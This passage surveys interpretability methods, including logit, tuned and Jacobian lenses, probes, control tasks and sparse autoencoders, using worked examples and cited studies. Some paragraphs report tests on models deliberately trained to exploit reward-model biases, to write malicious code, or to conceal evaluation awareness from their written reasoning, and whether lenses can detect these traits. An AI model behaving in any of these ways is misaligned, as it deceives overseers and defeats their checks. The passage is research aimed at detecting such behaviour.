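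Training the tools that find features in snapshots takes far more data than tracing one answer does. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes to produce Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for its open Gemma 3 models. Collecting activations can also be slow. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* gives the example of collecting them on 3 billion tokens from a large model, which would take 347 days at 100 tokens per second but a little over a day at 30,000, roughly the speed Goodfire was aiming for.

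For a single answer, though, a researcher can record every layer, and anyone with the weights can rerun the prompt to get a layer that was left out. The step between two neighbouring snapshots can therefore be unexplained even when no data is missing. Suppose the number 21 is not represented in the residual stream after layer 29 but is represented after layer 30. The researcher knows exactly what vector layer 30 added, and can divide it into the contributions of its attention heads and its MLP. But they still can't tell from the recording which of the things represented after layer 29 the network used to produce the 21, or by what rule.

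### Errors that enter with the recording

A snapshot taken from the wrong token produces numbers that look normal, so the mistake is easy to miss. If a model's vocabulary has one token for "17" but needs two for "1,017", every later token shifts by one position, so position 9 can be a bracket in one prompt and a plus sign in the other. Garg and Beck damaged natural-language prompts in four ways, but they could use only word replacement and misspelling when they swapped activations between prompts. Deleting words or inserting sentences would have misaligned the positions.

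This mistake can also happen when several prompts run at once. vLLM, a popular program for running language models quickly, puts the tokens of all the prompts in a batch into one long table, so the last row corresponds to the last token of only one prompt. *vLLM-Lens*, a recording tool, tracks where each prompt starts and ends so that it can return the right rows.

A few enormous activations can also dominate an analysis. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that the largest activation in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B had a size of 2,622, while the median size was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in each snapshot they displayed were massive, and these were always in the same two entries of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. If activations are averaged over a ten-token prompt, the largest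 one alone contributes 262 to its entry, over a thousand times the typical size, so the averages for two unrelated prompts can look almost identical.

The model's accuracy depends on these activations, but they contain very little information about the prompt. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%, but setting the same four to their usual values didn't change accuracy. Leaving out the affected tokens or rescaling each entry by how much it normally varies works better than subtracting the usual value, because the largest activation would still vary by about 141 from text to text after the subtraction.

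The problem mainly affects the residual stream. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that massive activations typically emerge in early layers of language models and then persist in the stream. Sun and colleagues prevented them by adding fixed terms to the attention step. A different redesign failed in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026). Researchers gave two small models a separate, protected channel for the answer, but the outlier at the first token reappeared inside it.

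Rounding causes smaller discrepancies. With 2 bytes per number, an activation has only two or three reliable digits, and doing the same operations in a different order changes the last one. A hook can also do this by forcing the program to round and store a number that it would otherwise have passed straight on. In a small Qwen model, Yu and colleagues found that hooks on MLP outputs did not change the model's output at all, while hooks on queries and keys changed it slightly. With 4 bytes per number, the difference disappeared. Such changes rarely matter, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

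Software updates have caused worse trouble. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a change to Hugging Face's Transformers, the standard library for open models. Layers in Llama and Qwen models used to return their activations inside a bundle, but a new version returned them without it. Code that asked for the first item in the bundle could then get the activations for only the first prompt in the batch, with no error message. The nnterp tool checks the shapes of a model's outputs when it loads, and it detected the change on the first day. Dumas describes such checks as sanity tests rather than guarantees.

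### Open tools and closed models

Earlier versions of TransformerLens, a widely used library for recording activations, rebuilt each model in the library's own code, which made comparisons easy but could introduce small differences from the original. Version 3.0 instead wraps the original model and covers 48 model designs (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). It also no longer adjusts the weights on loading unless the user asks. Those adjustments changed a model's activations but not its predictions, so snapshots from the two versions may not match.

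Recording activations from large models requires either faster software or computers run by someone else. vLLM-Lens recorded one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model about 8 times faster than plain Hugging Face code and 45 times faster than TransformerLens, though its developers ran these comparisons on the cluster they had tuned it for. They have also used it on Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, but it only handles the residual stream. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) announced the August 2026 release of the engine behind the services of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models.

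Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) took the other approach in *NNsight and NDIF*. A researcher writes an experiment with the NNsight library and sends it to NDIF, a shared service that keeps large open models running. Csordás and colleagues did most of their work on Llama 3.1 70B this way. Researchers still have to download the results, and users of a European counterpart, *eDIF* (2025), ran into long downloads. At 100 megabits per second, downloading the 13 gigabytes from a single long answer would take about 17 minutes, and the 1.3 terabytes from a million tokens about 29 hours.

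None of these tools works on a closed model such as Claude, because a hook has to run on the machine that holds the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that the commercial services for such models don't supply activations. Only the company's staff and anyone it gives access to can record them. Outsiders can repeat an experiment on an open model, but they can't record their own snapshot of Claude to check a published one.

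## Reading a snapshot as a ranked list of words

A lens reads a snapshot of the residual stream by scoring and ranking every token in the model's vocabulary. Of the ways to read a snapshot, this takes the least compute. The main lenses differ in how they account for the layers between the snapshot and the output.

### The logit lens

A language model already has a way to turn a vector into words, the unembedding matrix that it uses after its last layer. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist tried the same matrix on GPT-2's earlier layers and described the results in *interpreting GPT*. Researchers call the raw scores logits, so this became the logit lens:

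logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the snapshot, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax converts scores into probabilities.

The readouts often made sense. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top word partway through the network was the ending "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early prediction was "million", but the final prediction was a comma, and the text continued with "billion".

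The method only works if earlier layers use the same directions for words as the last layer. Nostalgebraist pointed out that the lens would produce nonsense on a model that did the same computation as GPT-2 but rotated the vector at every layer.

A stream with two entries and a vocabulary of two words is enough to show the problem. Suppose the score for "cat" is the first entry and the score for "dog" is the second. A snapshot from a middle layer is (3, 1), and the later layers swap the two entries, which they can do by adding (−2, 2). The final vector is (1, 3), so the model says "dog" with a probability of 0.88. The logit lens skips the swap and gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. (The example leaves out the rescaling.)

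Similar errors can occur with real models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in the open models BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word was often just the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens consistently favoured some tokens over others. They measured this bias with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The lens's average probabilities differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits.

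### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' solution was to learn a translation from each layer to the last:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

Each layer has its own matrix A and offset b. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts A and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. In the two-word example, training would produce an A that swaps the entries, and the lens would correctly give "dog".

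On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens did. Belrose and colleagues also identified the directions in the stream that most affected the lens's output. Removing these directions from the model's activations tended to change the model's output disproportionately too, so the lens and the model relied on at least some of the same directions.

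The training objective rewards the lens for giving the final answer early, even if the model hasn't computed it yet. This is a serious flaw in a tool for finding intermediate steps. Suppose a middle layer represents "spider", and the prompt asks how many legs the animal has. A lens that outputs "8" at that layer does better in training than one that outputs "spider", because "8" is the model's final output.

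Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found this problem when they compared lenses for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). On a prompt that required the model to think of Mars in order to answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onward. Their own lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". They had picked the prompts in this comparison to illustrate the problem, but the tuned lens also came last in a larger test on six sets of prompts with known intermediates. It found almost none of the intermediates in the two sets where the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

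Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the layers, A hardly changed the vector, and nearly all the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the offset b. Because b is the same for every snapshot, that advantage can't reflect anything about the particular prompt.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a lens that instead measures how small changes to a snapshot affect the final layer. In the two-word example, raising the snapshot's first entry from 3 to 3.1 raises the final vector's second entry from 3 to 3.1 and leaves its first entry unchanged. Raising the snapshot's second entry changes only the final vector's first entry. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. Here its rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and multiplying it by (3, 1) gives (1, 3), so the lens gives "dog".

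In a real model, the effect of a small change depends on the prompt, and attention can carry it to later token positions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore took an average for each layer:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

The fraction stands for how much each entry of the final-layer vector at position t′ changes for a small change in each entry of the snapshot at position t. The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onward, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. Once J has been computed for a layer, reading a snapshot takes one extra multiplication:

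Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged.

The averaging is meant to separate a concept from its use in one prompt. In a question about legs, strengthening "spider" might mostly make the model more likely to say "8". Across a thousand unrelated passages, strengthening it should most consistently make the model more likely to say "spider" itself. The readout is therefore a list of words that the snapshot would tend to make the model say, now or later, in a typical context. It predicts the next token poorly, and the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at this. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the readouts included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

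The Jacobian lens ranked the known intermediates higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets of prompts. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and word associations, and larger on the other four sets, which included sums that depend on the order of operations. Even a Jacobian lens made from only ten passages outperformed the other two. Gurnee and colleagues compare what the lens finds to consciously accessible information in people, but they take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

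### 21, then 42, then 49

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Opus 4.5 as it answered "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". At the "=" sign, none of 21, 42 and 49 ranked highly in roughly the first third of the layers. All three then climbed the list together. 21 reached first place about 71% of the way through the layers, followed by 42 about 8 percentage points later and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, so 8 percentage points is about two samples.

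This is good evidence that the model works out the bracket first. Neither 21 nor 42 is in the prompt or the answer, so both are very unlikely to top a list of the whole vocabulary in the right order by chance. A model that multiplied out the bracket would produce 8, 34 and 41 on its way to 49.

But a number may top the list at a different depth from the one where the model computes it. The three numbers rose together before they separated, so 49 was already rising before 21 reached the top. The model may have already estimated the answer roughly. Or all numbers may become more prominent when a model does arithmetic, in which case 23 and 47, which play no part in this sum, should have risen too. The ranks of 34 and 41 would also be worth checking, because the model could be using a second method at the same time. A method that computed only the answer's last digit would be harder to spot,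 because a list of tokens has no obvious entry for "ends in 9".

The readout also doesn't establish that the model uses the 21. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies the Jacobian lens to additions with carries in the open model Olmo-3-7B. It explicitly treats its readouts as descriptions, not as evidence of use. For Opus 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues provide much stronger support than the ranking. They report that activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another, confirmed that the depths where the numbers appear are the ones that matter for the computation.

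Even so, the model may not use the direction that the lens associates with the token "21" when it does arithmetic. In an experiment on questions about number words, the researchers swapped one number's lens direction for another's. The model never gave the answer that fitted the new number in 48 trials at normal strength. The researchers suggest that the model either computes with small numbers outside the representations the lens finds, or represents them in directions that don't line up with the number tokens.

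### Whether layers refine a guess

Nostalgebraist noticed that the logit lens's probabilities gradually approached GPT-2's final ones, and suggested that the model almost immediately turns its input into a guess about the next token, then refines that guess layer by layer. Belrose and colleagues took a similar view, which they call iterative inference, and found that the tuned lens's predictions generally improved with depth. If the model only refined an early guess, its reasoning path would be a series of successive versions of its answer.

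However, the readouts would converge even if no layer were refining anything, because each layer adds to the residual stream and later snapshots therefore contain more of the final sum. Suppose that each of 48 layers added a random vector of the same length. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are unrelated. In a space with many dimensions, the similarity between the stream after n layers and the final vector would be about √(n/48), or 0.5 after 12 layers, 0.71 after 24 and 0.87 after 36. The logit lens would show a list getting steadily closer to the final one, although the early layers had no information about what the later ones would add.

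Nostalgebraist considered a related explanation. Because layers add to the stream, a network tends to keep using the same directions, and weight decay encourages it to spread a change over many layers. Nostalgebraist thought this could explain the smooth convergence, but not why the input token seemed to vanish so abruptly after the first layer. A later addition to the post showed that the input token often still ranked fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000, so it had vanished less completely than it first seemed.

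A trained lens has the same problem. A and b have less computation to approximate when the snapshot comes from a later layer, so the fit should improve with depth regardless of what the layers compute.

The content of the early guesses is better evidence for refinement than their accuracy is. Random additions would not turn "aut" into "autoreceptor", a real word that fits the grammar. But some answers appear late and suddenly. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the prompt repeated the phrase "when people say" and the next word was clearly going to be "plasma" again, yet "plasma" reached the top of the list only in the very last layers.

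The Jacobian lens's readouts fit the idea of successive drafts less well, because earlier readouts such as "Mars" and 21 are not rough drafts of the later "red" and 49. The lens's accuracy at predicting the next token is also near zero in the early layers, rises slowly through the middle and jumps in the last few. The tuned lens predicts the token much earlier in the same model, so how gradual the process looks depends partly on the lens. Refinement is a poor description of how a model computes 42 from 4 and 17, but it is probably a fair description of how late layers settle on a token. That would fit Csordás and colleagues' finding that layers in the second half mostly affect the current prediction.

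### What a list of words leaves out

All three lenses can list only single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that "blackmail" appeared as "black", and that "photosynthesis" appeared as "phot" at best. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a reader who sees only "photo" can't tell whether the model represents photoperiodism or another word that starts the same way. The restriction also affects arithmetic, because a number the tokenizer splits in two has no entry of its own in the list.

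To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues made a variant of the lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the model's activations from just before it produced that word. This variant ranked "photosynthesis" first where the original lens gave "phot", but it sometimes showed the answer in place of the intermediate steps, much like the tuned lens. Methods that describe a snapshot in sentences can express more, but they take more computation and are more likely to produce fabricated details.

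A list also doesn't show how its words relate to each other. If it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", the model may be representing the fact that spiders have eight legs, or only the three separate concepts.

Averaging the Jacobian causes a different kind of error. In the two-word example, suppose the later layers swap the entries on half of all prompts and leave them unchanged on the other half. Every entry of the average Jacobian is then 0.5. Multiplying it by (3, 1) gives (2, 2), so the lens rates "cat" and "dog" as equally likely, even though the model scores one well above the other on every prompt. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that, in general, an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians being averaged. Each Jacobian is also accurate only for small changes, but the lens applies the average to the whole snapshot.

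In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) worked out when the average should still be useful. If activations followed a bell curve, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best straight-line fit from the snapshot to the average of the final-layer vectors that follow. For example, if x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average slope of x³ is 3, and so is the slope of the best-fitting line. But if x is always close to 1 or −1, the average slope is still about 3, while the best-fitting line has a slope of about 1.

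This result weakens the contrast that Gurnee and colleagues draw between their causal Jacobian lens and the correlational tuned lens, because under the bell-curve assumption the Jacobian lens is also a best-fitting predictor. It predicts an average over present and later positions, while the tuned lens predicts the next token, which may partly explain why the two lenses give different results. The equivalence is only approximate, because real activations don't follow a bell curve exactly and later vectors depend on more than one snapshot.

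In the open model Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the lens's errors were largest in early layers, where the most computation remains. A small share of position pairs dominated the average. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or its near neighbours, and others involved a few positions with unusually wide influence. So although the formula includes all later positions, much of the readout concerns what the model is about to say. Yan and colleagues, who describe their work as still in progress, found that the lens was better at finding intermediates when it used only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects.

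The errors could explain why readouts in the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether those layers lack anything the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails to read it. One of their experiments suggests that something changes in the model at about that depth. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the name of a country with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. They then measured, without using the lens, how close the activations were to those for each country alone. In early layers, the activations varied smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the layers, they were usually close to one country or the other, and switched sharply between them. This makes it less likely that the lens alone produces the boundary, though the earlier layers could still contain readable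 intermediates.

### How much of the snapshot the words describe

Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt snapshots from a few of the Jacobian lens's token directions, usually no more than 25. They subtracted the variance that the same number of random directions could explain, and this sparse component then accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations at any layer.

This means that a short list of words captures only a small part of how snapshots differ from one another. That part can still matter a great deal, because variance measures the size of differences rather than their influence. The lens also uses the other 90% of the vector, since it multiplies the whole snapshot by J to produce the ranked list.

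The model still uses much of the information that is missing from the list. In one test, Claude continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have tracked their length in some form, but no numbers appeared near the top of the readouts anywhere in the prompt. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the same passage. The pattern was similar across eleven passages.

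### Tests on other models

Gurnee and colleagues released their code, and other researchers have made Jacobian lenses for open models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) used 300 passages to do this, and the lens for Olmo-3-7B was made with 616.

An independent comparison found a smaller advantage for the Jacobian lens over the logit lens than Anthropic's tests did. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both lenses on Minerva-7B to look for suppressed tokens, which the model represents but does not output. The Jacobian lens found slightly more at every range of depths. For example, it found 14 against the logit lens's 12 in the earliest layers, and 25 against 21 between 61% and 94% of the way through the model. In the middle layers, where the Jacobian lens should do best, it found four cases that the logit lens missed and missed none that the logit lens found.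 If the lenses were equally good, a 4–0 split in either direction would happen one time in eight. The result is consistent with a real advantage, but the comparison is too small to confirm one.

Models with known hidden behaviour provide a harder test. Gurnee and colleagues examined two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to appeal to the biases of the systems that scored its answers, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". These words appeared even when the prompts were ordinary and the models' answers looked normal. However, both traits were permanent, so the test only required that they show up somewhere.

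Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested whether the lens could detect something that changes from prompt to prompt. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign "§" in its answer when it recognized that it was being evaluated, and to avoid mentioning the evaluation in its written reasoning. They then added up the probability the lens gave to words about evaluation before the model wrote the sign, and checked whether this total predicted which answers would contain it.

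Donnelly and colleagues scored each method by how often it rated a random run with the sign above a random run without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The best of 22 ways of using the lens had a median score of 0.717 across four sets of prompts. It scored 0.821 on conversations with real users but only 0.516 on the hardest set. Choosing the best of 22 after seeing the results probably makes the lens look better than it is. The readout labelled as Anthropic's scored 0.531, barely better than guessing. They concluded that none of the methods they tried, including the lens, was a reliable detector.

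The poor result could have causes other than a weakness in the lens itself. The sign mostly followed clues that a prompt was a test question, such as a structured answer format, rather than suspicion about the user's intentions, so words about evaluation may have been the wrong ones to look for. Donnelly and colleagues also made the lens from the original model, so that it could not learn what "§" meant, and then used it on the retrained one, which may have made it less accurate. Belrose and colleagues had found that a tuned lens made for LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, as one made for Vicuna. But Vicuna was not trained to keep a concept out of its words, and a lens that depends on what a model tends to say could be more sensitive to such training.

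## Finding chosen quantities with probes and unknown ones with learned features

A lens can only output tokens from the model's vocabulary, but many properties, such as whether a statement is false or how many brackets are still open, have no obvious token. To look for one of these properties, researchers train a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts the property from a snapshot. When they don't know which properties to look for, they can use a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of features from unlabeled snapshots.

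### Training a probe

To look for the 21 in "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", a researcher could record snapshots from thousands of similar sums, all at the same layer and position, and label each one with the value of its bracket. Training then adjusts a table of weights A and a list of offsets b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed:

probe(h) = softmax(Ah + b)

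*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) calls this a linear probe. It resembles the tuned lens but learns to predict the researcher's labels instead of the model's next token. For a numerical quantity, the probe can drop the softmax and output a single number, w·h + b, where w·h means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products.

The researcher then tests the probe on held-out sums, which were not used in training, because a linear probe on snapshots with 8,192 entries can fit almost any labels on a few hundred examples, even random ones. If 4 + 17 appears in both the training and held-out sets with different multipliers, the probe can learn that this pair goes with 21. Holding out every sum that contains the pair means the probe must recognize 21 from what it learned on other pairs, such as 5 + 16. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates,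 Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes the same precaution for probes of moral content, where the held-out set contains every example with a particular word, such as "betray".

Training a separate probe at each layer gives a curve of accuracy by layer. If the curve is near chance up to layer 30 and near 100% afterward, the probed quantity becomes readable at about layer 30. The shape of the curve depends on the quantity as well as the network. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small four-layer networks to track either how deeply brackets were nested or whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. In the transformer, bracket depth was perfectly readable after the first layer, while the odd-or-even value became readable gradually. Several layers often tie for the highest accuracy, in which case no single layer is best.

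### Readable but unused

A probe can find a 21 that the network never computed. Suppose two entries of the residual stream hold 4 and 17, and the network multiplies out the bracket:

2 × 4 + 2 × 17 + 7 = 8 + 34 + 7 = 49

A probe with a weight of 1 on each of the two entries outputs 4 + 17 = 21. It gets every held-out sum right because it does the addition itself.

In Jiang's bracket task, the depth equals the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets. A linear probe can therefore read the depth from any layer that contains the two counts, whether or not the network has subtracted one from the other.

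Now suppose an earlier layer does add 4 and 17 and writes 21 into a third entry, but every later layer gives that entry a weight of zero. The probe reads the 21 correctly, although the answer doesn't depend on it. High accuracy shows that a value is decodable, meaning the probe's formula can extract it from the snapshot, but not that the network computed or used it.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in transformers that count objects in pictures, the activations a probe can read the count from aren't always the ones that affect the answer. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the objects' positions, but replacing the activations there no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at those positions changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence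 that a layer is irrelevant. The network may store the value in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the activations may carry something else that the answer depends on.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the snapshot and how much from the probe's ability to learn. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, out of 45 categories, from the activations of ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could do well on this task only by identifying the word and memorizing its category. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

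| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 neurons was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it was far better at memorizing. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words may be easier to identify in the first layer, which would help a probe that memorizes.

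*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that selectivity compares performance on two rather different kinds of problem, the real task and the control task. In the real task, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same category every time, so the best possible method for the control task is pure memorization.

Control tasks also wouldn't reveal that the probe, rather than the network, added 4 and 17. If each pair of numbers had a random label, a linear probe reading those two entries would do badly, so its selectivity would be high. A better check is to train an equally simple probe on the numbers in the prompt. If it also gets 21, the original probe's success doesn't show that the network computed the sum. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to look for signs that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. It requires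 both a control with randomized labels and a comparison with the strongest classifier that uses only surface features to distinguish the two sets of questions.

Some common controls are easier to pass. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 models to distinguish three classes and got accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91. Shuffling the labels lowered the average to 0.33, which is chance, so a fault in the testing procedure is unlikely. But shuffled labels have no pattern that carries over to new examples, so almost any probe would fail on them, including one that relied on the wording of the prompts.

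The best control depends on what else could explain the result. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which snapshots from a written chain of thought would succeed when copied into another run. Snapshots from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among snapshots from the same position, and probes trained on the real labels still did better. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) used both random labels and random directions as controls, and considered the spread of each control's scores as well as their average.

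### Deleting what the probe reads

To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, researchers often delete the probe's direction from the residual stream during the forward pass:

h′ = h − (h·w)w

Here w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Researchers conclude that the model needed the information if its accuracy falls sharply, and that it didn't if accuracy barely changes. Jiang argues that neither conclusion follows, because the information is usually still there.

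Suppose a network stores the value y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads only the first entry. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The model's accuracy will collapse if its later layers read the first entry and stay the same if they read the second. In both cases, a new probe could still read y from the second entry.

Jiang tested this by training new probes after deleting the direction. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. On the bracket task, the deletion reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, although a new probe could read the depth as well as before.

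A more thorough test is to find a direction, delete it, train a new probe and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. The researcher then deletes all of these directions at once while the model runs. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that Elazar and colleagues had measured how a model's performance changes after removing the directions that encode a property. Jiang added a comparison with deleting the same number of random directions. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy in relative terms when Jiang deleted the probes' directions, but less than 3% with random ones. In one case, deleting a single direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, which on its own would have suggested that the model didn't need the information, but deleting the full set removed almost all of the accuracy.

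The comparison with random directions shows that the loss isn't just general damage, but the deleted directions may also have carried something else the model needed. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read, and Jiang's largest model had 410 million parameters. Training a new probe after a deletion takes very little compute and shows whether the deletion removed the information.

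Jiang's results also show that the peak of an accuracy curve is a poor guide to where the network uses the value. In every pretrained model in the study, the value was easiest to read several layers after the layer where deleting it did the most damage.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can only find properties for which somebody has made labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns its own set of feature directions by rebuilding snapshots from them. It has two parts:

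encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

decoder: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the snapshot h into a sparse code z, a long list of feature strengths in which most entries are zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, which is a column of W_dec, by its strength and adds up the results to give ĥ, an approximation of the snapshot. Training minimizes the average of a loss with two terms:

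loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the snapshot and its approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight.

The three arrows used earlier to explain superposition show what the penalty does. The snapshot (0.5, 0.87) could come from two sets of strengths, (1, 1, 0) or (2, 2, 1), and both rebuild it exactly. The penalty is 2λ for the first set and 5λ for the second, so the first has the lower loss. ReLU rules out the third possibility, (0, 0, −1), because it doesn't allow negative strengths. The autoencoder therefore builds in the two assumptions from that example.

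The penalty also pushes the strengths below their true values. With λ = 0.1, the code (1, 1, 0) has a loss of 0.2, while (0.9, 0.9, 0) has a slightly lower loss of 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. Some newer designs, such as TopK, avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

In the example, the directions were known in advance, but a real autoencoder has to learn them along with the code. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on snapshots from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model. Each learned 73,728 features for a residual stream with 2,304 entries, with between 80 and 320 active in a typical snapshot. Training on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

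### How features get their labels

Training gives each feature a direction but no label. To write the labels, Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 passages that activated each feature most strongly and asked a language model, GPT-4o mini, for a short description, such as "sentiment terms". They then gave a second copy of the model the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to pick out the ones that did. Each label's score is the share of passages the second copy classified correctly. Scores averaged 0.90 for one common type of autoencoder, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

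A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active, but it doesn't measure what the feature does in the network. The procedure also depends on the examples that activate the feature most strongly, which may not be typical of its weaker activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls this interpretive step "sometimes-difficult" and adds that the learned features can have unpredictable gaps in what they cover.

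### What the reconstruction misses

Researchers usually judge the reconstruction by the fraction of variance it explains, where a score of 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average snapshot. One of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders, with 160 features active on average, scored 0.85. The other 15% of the variance doesn't appear in any feature, so an intermediate result stored there would go unnoticed.

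Even the part that the autoencoder rebuilds well may not consist of the network's own features. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-entry snapshots from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance. But three designs found only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best, TopK, found 43%. The features they found were almost all among the most common.

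The artificial features were independent, unlike those in a real network, and Korznikov and colleagues think a more realistic test would only be harder. The bias toward common features is a particular problem for reconstructing a reasoning path, because a feature such as "the bracket comes to 21" would rarely be active in ordinary text, and leaving it out would hardly affect the reconstruction error.

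### Different features from different seeds

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If the features belonged to the model, autoencoders trained with different seeds should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same snapshots in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched each feature in one autoencoder to a counterpart in the other and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

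For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% were shared. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000, 42% were. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some unmatched features had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87, but the other autoencoder had nothing similar. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

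The overlap was greater between autoencoders with the original sparsity penalty than between TopK ones, although TopK autoencoders recovered the known features best in Korznikov and colleagues' test. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger sets of features reduced it.

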